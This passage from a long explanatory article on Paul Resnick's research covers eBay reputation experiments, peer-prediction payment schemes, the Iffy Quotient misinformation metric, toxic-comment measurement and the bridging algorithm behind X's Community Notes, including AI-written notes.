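In the 198 usable pairs, 63 per cent of lots sold under the established name and 56 per cent under the new ones. Taking unsold lots into account, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more to the established seller, or a little over a dollar on a typical $15 lot. An earlier version, *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2003), gave the difference as 7.6 per cent, so both figures are in circulation. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence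 interval from about −1 to +19 per cent.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of complaints. The researchers used invented buyers to purchase lots from three of the new seller names and left one or two negative comments on each. Swanson then offered 35 more matched pairs. He sold 14 lots under the names with complaints and 16 under those without, with no measurable difference in what buyers were willing to pay.

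The second experiment was too small to show that complaints are harmless. The researchers thought that most buyers had looked only at the overall score, which barely differed between the sellers, and had not clicked through to the comments. They cited Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that the percentage of negative feedback affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. This fits the evidence from 1999 that the score hid useful information.

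The main experiment supports the prediction that newcomers are at a disadvantage until they build a reputation, but the public score may not explain the whole difference in price. People who had left feedback for Swanson made up 24 per cent of the bidders on lots under his usual name, counting each bidder once per lot, but only 11 per cent under the new names. Some may have paid more because they remembered him. The experiment also could not show that reputation makes sellers honest, because the same honest dealer sold under every name. To find out whether an 8 per cent premium is enough to deter cheating, Resnick and colleagues would have needed to know how much a seller could gain by cheating and how many sales it takes to build a good reputation.

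### Paying for honest reports

If unhappy buyers stay silent, a website could pay people for feedback, but it would then need a way to reward honesty. A weather forecast can be checked against the weather, but nobody can check whether a diner really disliked a meal. Paying people when they agree with other raters does not solve the problem, because someone who has a bad meal at a popular restaurant still expects the next diner to enjoy eating there, and would earn more by claiming to have enjoyed it too.

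Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution they called peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, final version 2005). It uses a proper scoring rule, which pays forecasters so that they expect to earn most by stating the probabilities they really believe. One such rule scores a forecast as the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 0.8 scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it stays dry. Adding a constant turns these negative scores into payments without changing the incentive.

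In peer prediction, raters say only whether their experience was good or bad, and the system calculates the probabilities. It uses each report to forecast another rater's report, then scores the forecast against what that other rater actually says.

Suppose good and bad products are equally common. A good product gives people a good experience with probability 0.85, and a bad product does so with probability 0.45. The overall chance of a good experience is 0.65. After one rater has a good experience, the probability that the product is good rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.85) ÷ 0.65, or about 0.65. The chance that another rater will also have a good experience is therefore (0.65 × 0.85) + (0.35 × 0.45), or about 0.71. If the first rater has a bad experience, the chance that the other will have a good one is about 0.54, by the same calculation.

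If the other rater is honest, the expected scores are as follows:

| Rater's own experience | Chance that the other rater's is good | Expected score for honesty | Expected score for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.71 | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Bad | 0.54 | −0.69 | −0.76 |

For example, a rater who truthfully reports a good experience expects 0.71 × ln 0.71 + 0.29 × ln 0.29, or −0.60. Lying would replace the forecast of 0.71 with one of 0.54, which the rater knows is too low. (Rounding the probabilities before calculating changes some of these scores by 0.01.)

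The unhappy diner in the bottom row still thinks the next report is more likely to be good than bad, so paying raters for agreement would encourage this diner to lie. Under peer prediction, falsely reporting a good experience would lower the diner's expected score, because it would commit the diner to a forecast of 0.71 when the true chance is 0.54.

If giving an honest opinion takes effort, the system can multiply all the scores by a number large enough to make the effort worthwhile. Honesty is still the best choice, provided that the other raters are honest too.

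### Objections and later methods

The main objection to peer prediction is that raters can score higher by agreeing to give uninformative reports. If everyone in the example always reports a good experience, the forecast always gives a 0.71 probability that another rater will report one too, and the other rater always does. Each rater scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest raters average about −0.63. No rater gains by breaking the agreement alone.

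Miller and colleagues recognised the danger of collusion. They suggested choosing the other rater at random after the reports were in, which would make private deals harder. This does not help when everybody gives the same answer. They also showed how to make raters fund one another's payments, so that a group could not enrich all its members by colluding. Even then, colluding would spare lazy raters the effort of forming an opinion. As a last resort, they suggested looking for suspicious patterns and bringing in an outside expert.

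Another difficulty is that the system needs accurate estimates of how common good products are and how often each kind of product pleases people, and the raters have to share those estimates. A rater with information the system lacks may be tempted to misreport to correct its forecast. Miller and colleagues proposed estimating the probabilities from past ratings, or asking raters for their beliefs before they tried the product.

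Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, described a method that does not need these probabilities in advance. People answer a question and predict how others will answer it, and the method rewards people whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more widespread than others do. Respondents still need to start from shared beliefs, and they have to make an extra prediction.

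Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used ratings of several items instead. Their method rewards two raters for agreeing about the same item and subtracts how often they agree about different items. In the example above, honest raters agree 62.5 per cent of the time about the same product and 54.5 per cent of the time about different ones, so they gain on average. If everyone always says "good", both figures are 100 per cent and the reward is zero. The method does not require the probabilities in advance.

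These methods remove the reward for giving every item the same rating, but raters could still agree to judge restaurants by something easy to see, such as the street each one is on. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown (2016) raised this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They argued that it can be better to have a trusted evaluator check a few items and to score raters only against those checks.

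In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2014) had people play a repeated game with payments based on a form of peer prediction. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, while most of those paid without peer prediction told the truth. Peer prediction payments may therefore do harm where people are already inclined to be honest, as many eBay buyers seem to have been.

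More recent work extends the idea from ratings to written reviews. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to estimate how well one review predicts another. They tested the method on reviews of papers submitted to an AI conference, and human reviews scored higher on average than those written by GPT-4. This shows that the scores can reflect quality, but not how reviewers would behave if their pay depended on the scores.

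### Building Successful Online Communities

Resnick also studied why people contribute to online groups without pay. In the CommunityLab project, he worked with computer scientists, economists and psychologists, among them Robert Kraut, a social psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kraut and Resnick brought the results together in *Building Successful Online Communities* (2012), writing some chapters with other members of the project. The book turns findings from social science into "design claims", statements about how a particular website feature will affect its users.

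One claim is that people contribute more when they have specific, challenging goals. Psychologists had found this in workplaces, and Kraut, Resnick and others tested it on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the GroupLens researchers at Minnesota. They emailed members to ask for more ratings, telling some to do their best and giving others a numerical target. Those with targets rated more films. The researchers had expected people to make less effort towards a group's target than towards their own, but members with group targets contributed more, so theories that hold in workplaces may need testing again online.

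Another claim is that a community can control misbehaviour better if changing pseudonyms is costly or impossible. The main support is Friedman and Resnick's proof, which depends on the assumptions of their game. The postcard experiment offers some indirect evidence, since buyers paid less to sellers with new names, but it did not vary how easily sellers could change names.

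## The Center for Social Media Responsibility and bridging algorithms, 2018 to 2026

Resnick argues that social media platforms need not stop people from publishing or seeking out misinformation, but should not help it spread. *Iffy Quotient* (Resnick, Ovadya and Gilchrist, 2018) sums up this position with a slogan from the researcher Renée DiResta, "Free speech is not the same as free reach." A platform's ranking software influences how many people see a story, so the company bears some responsibility when a false one reaches millions.

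He also argues that outsiders should measure how well platforms meet this responsibility. Companies already track page views and advertising revenue, and usually reward product managers for raising them. An outside measurement can draw attention to problems the company does not track. The public may also trust it more than a figure the company defined, calculated and chose to release. Resnick calls a repeated public measurement of this kind a platform health metric. He prefers it to "gotcha" stories about individual posts, because some bad posts are inevitable on such large services.

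To measure misinformation, Resnick and his co-authors defined it as information that most recipients would judge false or misleading after carefully considering all the evidence. A true claim would therefore count as misinformation if most recipients would still reject it after doing so. The definition also assumes that evidence improves people's judgment. A study that the Center for Social Media Responsibility publicised in 2023 supports this assumption. Paid online workers judged articles better, and with less partisan bias, when they searched for evidence or reviewed it.

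In January 2023, Resnick filed a brief in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a US Supreme Court case about whether platforms should be legally liable for what they recommend. The court disposed of the case that May without answering that question.

### The Center's history

The School of Information announced the Center in March 2018, and the university's provost helped fund it. Its first executive director was Garlin Gilchrist, a former Microsoft software developer and political organiser. Gilchrist soon took unpaid leave to campaign for office and became Michigan's lieutenant governor. Resnick, who had founded the Center, was its acting director by October 2018 and became director that December. Libby Hemphill, who studies the behaviour of politicians and political extremists on social media, became associate director in December 2020.

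The Center aimed to help platforms as well as monitor them. When it launched its first metric, the School's dean, Thomas Finholt, said the Center was working directly with social media companies, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *U-M tool measure 'iffy' news on social media* (2018). In 2021 the National Science Foundation awarded $750,000 to a team led by the Center's researchers for WiseDex, a project that combined crowd judgments with AI to help companies find posts that broke their misinformation rules.

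The Center still had a public contact in July 2026, its assistant director James Park. It is unclear whether Resnick was still director at the end of that year.

### How the Iffy Quotient works

The Center's first metric, the Iffy Quotient, estimates how much of the popular content on Facebook and Twitter (now X) comes from Iffy sites, the Center's term for websites that outside raters judge to publish misinformation often. In its latest form, the calculation has four steps:

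1. NewsWhip, a company that monitors social media, supplies the 5,000 web addresses (URLs) published each day that attracted the most engagement on each platform. On Facebook, engagement means reactions, shares and comments. On Twitter, it means tweets and retweets of links shared by accounts that NewsWhip follows.
2. The Center looks up each website in the ratings of NewsGuard, a company run by journalists. NewsGuard awards points for nine practices, such as correcting errors and avoiding deceptive headlines. A site with fewer than 60 points is Iffy, unless it is satire.
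3. If NewsGuard has not rated a site, the Center uses another rater, Media Bias/Fact Check. Sites on its lists of questionable sources or of conspiracy and pseudoscience are Iffy, and those on its other lists are OK.
4. The Center adds up the engagement with Iffy sites and divides it by the engagement with Iffy and OK sites together. It leaves out unrated sites and platforms such as YouTube, which carry material from many publishers.

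The Center has changed the formula twice. Suppose that 100 popular URLs include 6 from Iffy sites, 54 from OK sites and 40 from unrated sites. The Iffy URLs attract 20,000 reactions, shares and comments, and the OK ones 80,000. The three versions of the formula would give very different results:

| Version | Calculation | Iffy Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 ÷ (6 + 54 + 40) | 6% |
| 2019 | 6 ÷ (6 + 54) | 10% |
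| 2023 | 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 80,000) | 20% |

Weighting by engagement comes closer to measuring the public's attention, but it depends more on the accuracy of NewsWhip's counts. Results from different versions are not comparable.

### What the Iffy Quotient showed

The following figures use the 2019 version, which counts URLs. They come from the University of Michigan School of Information's *U-M's Iffy Quotient shows steady drop of questionable information on social media* (2019) and its *Social media bans, restrictions have mixed impact on potential misinformation* (2021).

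| Period | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2018 to 1 July 2019 | 12.2% to 7.2% | 11.1% to 10.9% |
| 5 to 13 January 2021 | 10.9% to 11.6% | 14.8% to 11.5% |

Resnick did not claim to know why Facebook's figure fell so much in 2018 and 2019. The company might have been policing content better, or people might have become less willing to share dubious stories.

The 2021 figures cover the days around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, after which both platforms suspended Donald Trump. Twitter also suspended about 70,000 other accounts. Iffy sites' share of engagement on Twitter fell from 24.3 to 9.5 per cent, an even sharper drop than in their share of URLs, while their share of engagement on Facebook barely moved. Both platforms' users were reacting to the same news, so the difference suggests that Twitter's mass suspensions had an effect, but it is not proof because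 the two platforms have different users. Earlier bans on the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, by Facebook in August 2018 and Twitter that September, had no immediate measurable effect.

The engagement version, which the Center also calculated for past years, varied widely. Twitter's figure reached nearly 30 per cent in November 2020, fell to 5.4 per cent in March 2022 and had risen to 22.6 per cent by January 2023. Facebook's exceeded 20 per cent in the summer of 2021 but was below 5 per cent for most of the first half of 2023. By mid-2023, Twitter's figure was more than three times Facebook's.

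According to the Center for Social Media Responsibility's *Iffy Quotient*, Twitter's figure had been rising sharply since June 2022. Elon Musk did not complete his purchase of the company until 27 October, so his ownership cannot explain how the rise began. The late-2022 figures are also less reliable, because the share of popular Twitter URLs from unrated sites grew from 33 per cent in mid-October to more than half by the end of the year.

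### Objections to the metric

The metric counts every story from an Iffy site as Iffy, including accurate ones. Resnick and colleagues accepted that it therefore overstates the amount of misinformation, but argued that the error should stay fairly stable, so that comparisons over time and between platforms are still meaningful.

That reply also depends on the ratings being stable. Jula Lühring and colleagues found that changes in which sites NewsGuard's database classes as untrustworthy can cause large swings in measured misinformation, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*. They recommended using the full point score instead of a pass mark, but the Iffy Quotient uses a pass mark of 60. Small changes in the Quotient are therefore weaker evidence of a real shift, though it would be hard to explain Twitter's swing from 5.4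 to 22.6 per cent by reclassification alone.

The choice of raters is also politically sensitive. Under Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, Fox News and Vox are OK, while Breitbart, on the right, and Occupy Democrats, on the left, are Iffy. The Center made NewsGuard its main source in 2019 because NewsGuard was more open about its criteria and judgments. Lühring and colleagues found no bias against conservative outlets in NewsGuard's ratings, although such bias is a common complaint. A reader may still reject NewsGuard's criteria.

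Companies could also improve the number without reducing misinformation. The metric includes popular stories that have nothing to do with public affairs, so a platform could lower its score by promoting more celebrity news from OK sites. Publishers can escape a bad rating by moving to a new web address, much as people online can escape a bad reputation by changing pseudonyms, a problem Resnick had studied earlier. The new site is unrated at first, so the calculation leaves it out. For data up to 2018, the Center identified some of these sites through automatic redirects from old addresses to new ones, but it stopped because the method was catching very few.

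Another reason for caution is that Resnick consulted for Facebook from 2018 to 2020 and the company funded his research. Both Iffy Quotient reports issued while he was a consultant showed more improvement at Facebook than at Twitter. Resnick described the metric as independent work.

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found a similar pattern using a different data supplier and a list of 570 sites known for false stories. Facebook engagement with those sites fell by nearly two-thirds from the end of 2016 to July 2018, while tweets linking to them rose slightly. Resnick's ties are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although a watchdog without such ties would have been easier to trust.

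### Measuring toxic comments

The Center's second metric estimated the percentage of comments that people would call hateful, offensive or toxic. Each day the researchers took the most popular news stories, kept those about serious subjects and collected equal numbers of comments on each from Reddit, X and YouTube. Perspective, a program made by Google's Jigsaw unit, then scored each comment.

People do not always object to comments with high scores, so the researchers also asked people to label a sample. If people objected to 30 per cent of the comments with a certain score, each new comment with that score would add 0.3 to the estimated total. Reddit had the best results, and YouTube consistently had the worst. Google owns both YouTube and Jigsaw, but there is no sign that this helped YouTube.

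X's figure on the Center for Social Media Responsibility's *H|O|T Speech Metric* did not rise significantly between October 2022 and June 2023, the first months of Musk's ownership. Hate speech may still have increased, because the metric covered only comments on leading news stories and combined hatred with ordinary swearing, so a rise in one could be offset by a fall in the other.

People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so it is hard to measure the accuracy of a program like Perspective. Resnick, Yuqing Kong, Grant Schoenebeck and Tim Weninger proposed a measure called rater equivalence for tasks with no correct answer to check against. As in peer prediction, each judgment is compared with another person's answer. For example, one rater might match another randomly chosen rater's labels 70 per cent of the time, while the combined judgment of three raters might match them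 75 per cent of the time. A program that also matches them 75 per cent of the time would have a rater equivalence of three. A company could then compare the cost of the program with the cost of hiring three people. A program with a high rater equivalence can still be unfair, since it may have learned prejudices that the raters share.

### The Brookings report on algorithmic bias

Resnick dealt with fairness more directly in a May 2019 report, written with Nicol Turner Lee and Genie Barton for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They wrote about algorithms that treat a group of people systematically worse without a relevant difference to justify it. One example was an Amazon recruiting tool that had learned from the CVs of mostly male applicants and marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

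They recommended that companies write a "bias impact statement" before using an algorithm, setting out what it decides, whom it could harm and how they would detect the harm. They also wanted lawmakers to update civil rights laws for digital services and to protect companies that use sensitive data to look for bias, because a company cannot easily check whether its software disadvantages a racial group, for example, without information about race. The proposals relied more on companies examining themselves than the Iffy Quotient did, because outsiders can count popular links but usually cannot see who applied for a job and was turned down.

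### Bridging and Community Notes

A platform that wants to limit misinformation still has to decide whose judgment to trust, and X's Community Notes relies on its users. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021, and Resnick studied its effectiveness during his Harvard visit.

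Community Notes scores notes with a bridging algorithm, which *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) described as a version of a standard recommender technique. GroupLens used patterns of agreement to find people like the reader, whereas Community Notes uses them to find notes that appeal to people unlike one another. Aviv Ovadya had been the Center's first chief technologist and designed the Iffy Quotient.

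X's software predicts each rating with this formula, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X estimates volunteers' viewpoints from their ratings instead of asking about their politics. The software finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, and people who tend to rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint numbers. A note appears if its general helpfulness score is at least 0.40.

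As a simplified example, suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and the first two terms of the formula add to 0.2 for every rater.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group rating it helpful | 75% | 100% |
| Smaller group rating it helpful | 75% | 0% |
| Simple average | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | −0.50 |
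| General helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Shown? | Yes | No |

Note B has the higher average only because the larger group likes it. For that group, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5), or 1. For the smaller group, it gives 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5), or 0. Viewpoint explains the whole difference between the groups, and what remains is too low for the note to appear. Both groups like Note A equally, so all of its support above the baseline counts as general helpfulness. The real software also penalizes large numbers, five times as heavily for general helpfulness as for viewpoint, so it tends to attribute support to viewpoint where it can.

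*Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X gives each person a single viewpoint number to avoid reading too much into limited data. A note could therefore win support from both ends of that scale but divide people in some other way, and the software would still treat it as bridging.

There is good evidence that notes work when they appear. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found that attaching a note to a false post reduced how much people engaged with it and how far it spread.

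However, most notes never appear. DDIA's *A deep dive into X's Community Notes* found that X had published 7.1 per cent of notes in English and 4.7 per cent of those in Spanish by March 2025. The Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* put the share at 10.9 per cent of about 2.2 million notes in mid-2026. The system is supposed to reject poor and partisan notes, so a low rate is not necessarily a failure. More worryingly, ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that only 10 per cent of a sample of false posts about hurricanes had a visible note.

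Notes also tend to arrive late, so many people will have seen a false post before its note appears. ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours, and *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an average of about 24 hours. DDIA reported an average of 14 days in 2025, but it measured the time until a note was definitively published.

The need for agreement also gives each side something close to a veto, which makes partisan notes harder to publish but may make accurate ones easier to block. In June 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* described users urging their followers to rate notes on their posts as unhelpful.

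X has allowed people to submit AI-written notes since July 2025. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. AI can supply more notes, perhaps faster, but people with different views still have to rate them. GroupLens had a similar difficulty getting ratings, because its users read far more articles than they rated.

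Resnick hopes that bridging could also help choose the ordinary posts people see. He accepts that outrage engages people but doubts that only outrage does. In an interview reported by Hindi (2025) in *Can algorithms bring us closer together?*, he suggested that an algorithm might find the wisest remarks of people one disagrees with, and asked whether connecting across political differences could be "ice cream instead of broccoli". Community Notes ratings can't show whether people would enjoy such connections, because volunteers rate notes for helpfulness, not enjoyment. By June 2025, X was testing bridging on ordinary posts, which is closer to what he has in mind.

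### The end of the public data

The Center also ran a Community Notes Monitor, which let the public follow how X's system was working. It has since stopped updating the Monitor and both of its platform health metrics. The data end in July 2025 for the Iffy Quotient, March 2026 for the toxic comments metric and May 2026 for the Monitor. The Center keeps the data in an archive but gives no reason for stopping the updates.

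When the Iffy Quotient launched, Resnick said that continuous publication would provide accountability when things got worse and credibility when companies claimed progress. Researchers can still use the archives to study past changes, but not to see how platforms are doing now. The Monitor's data end in the month that AI contributors were found to be writing half of the visible notes on X.
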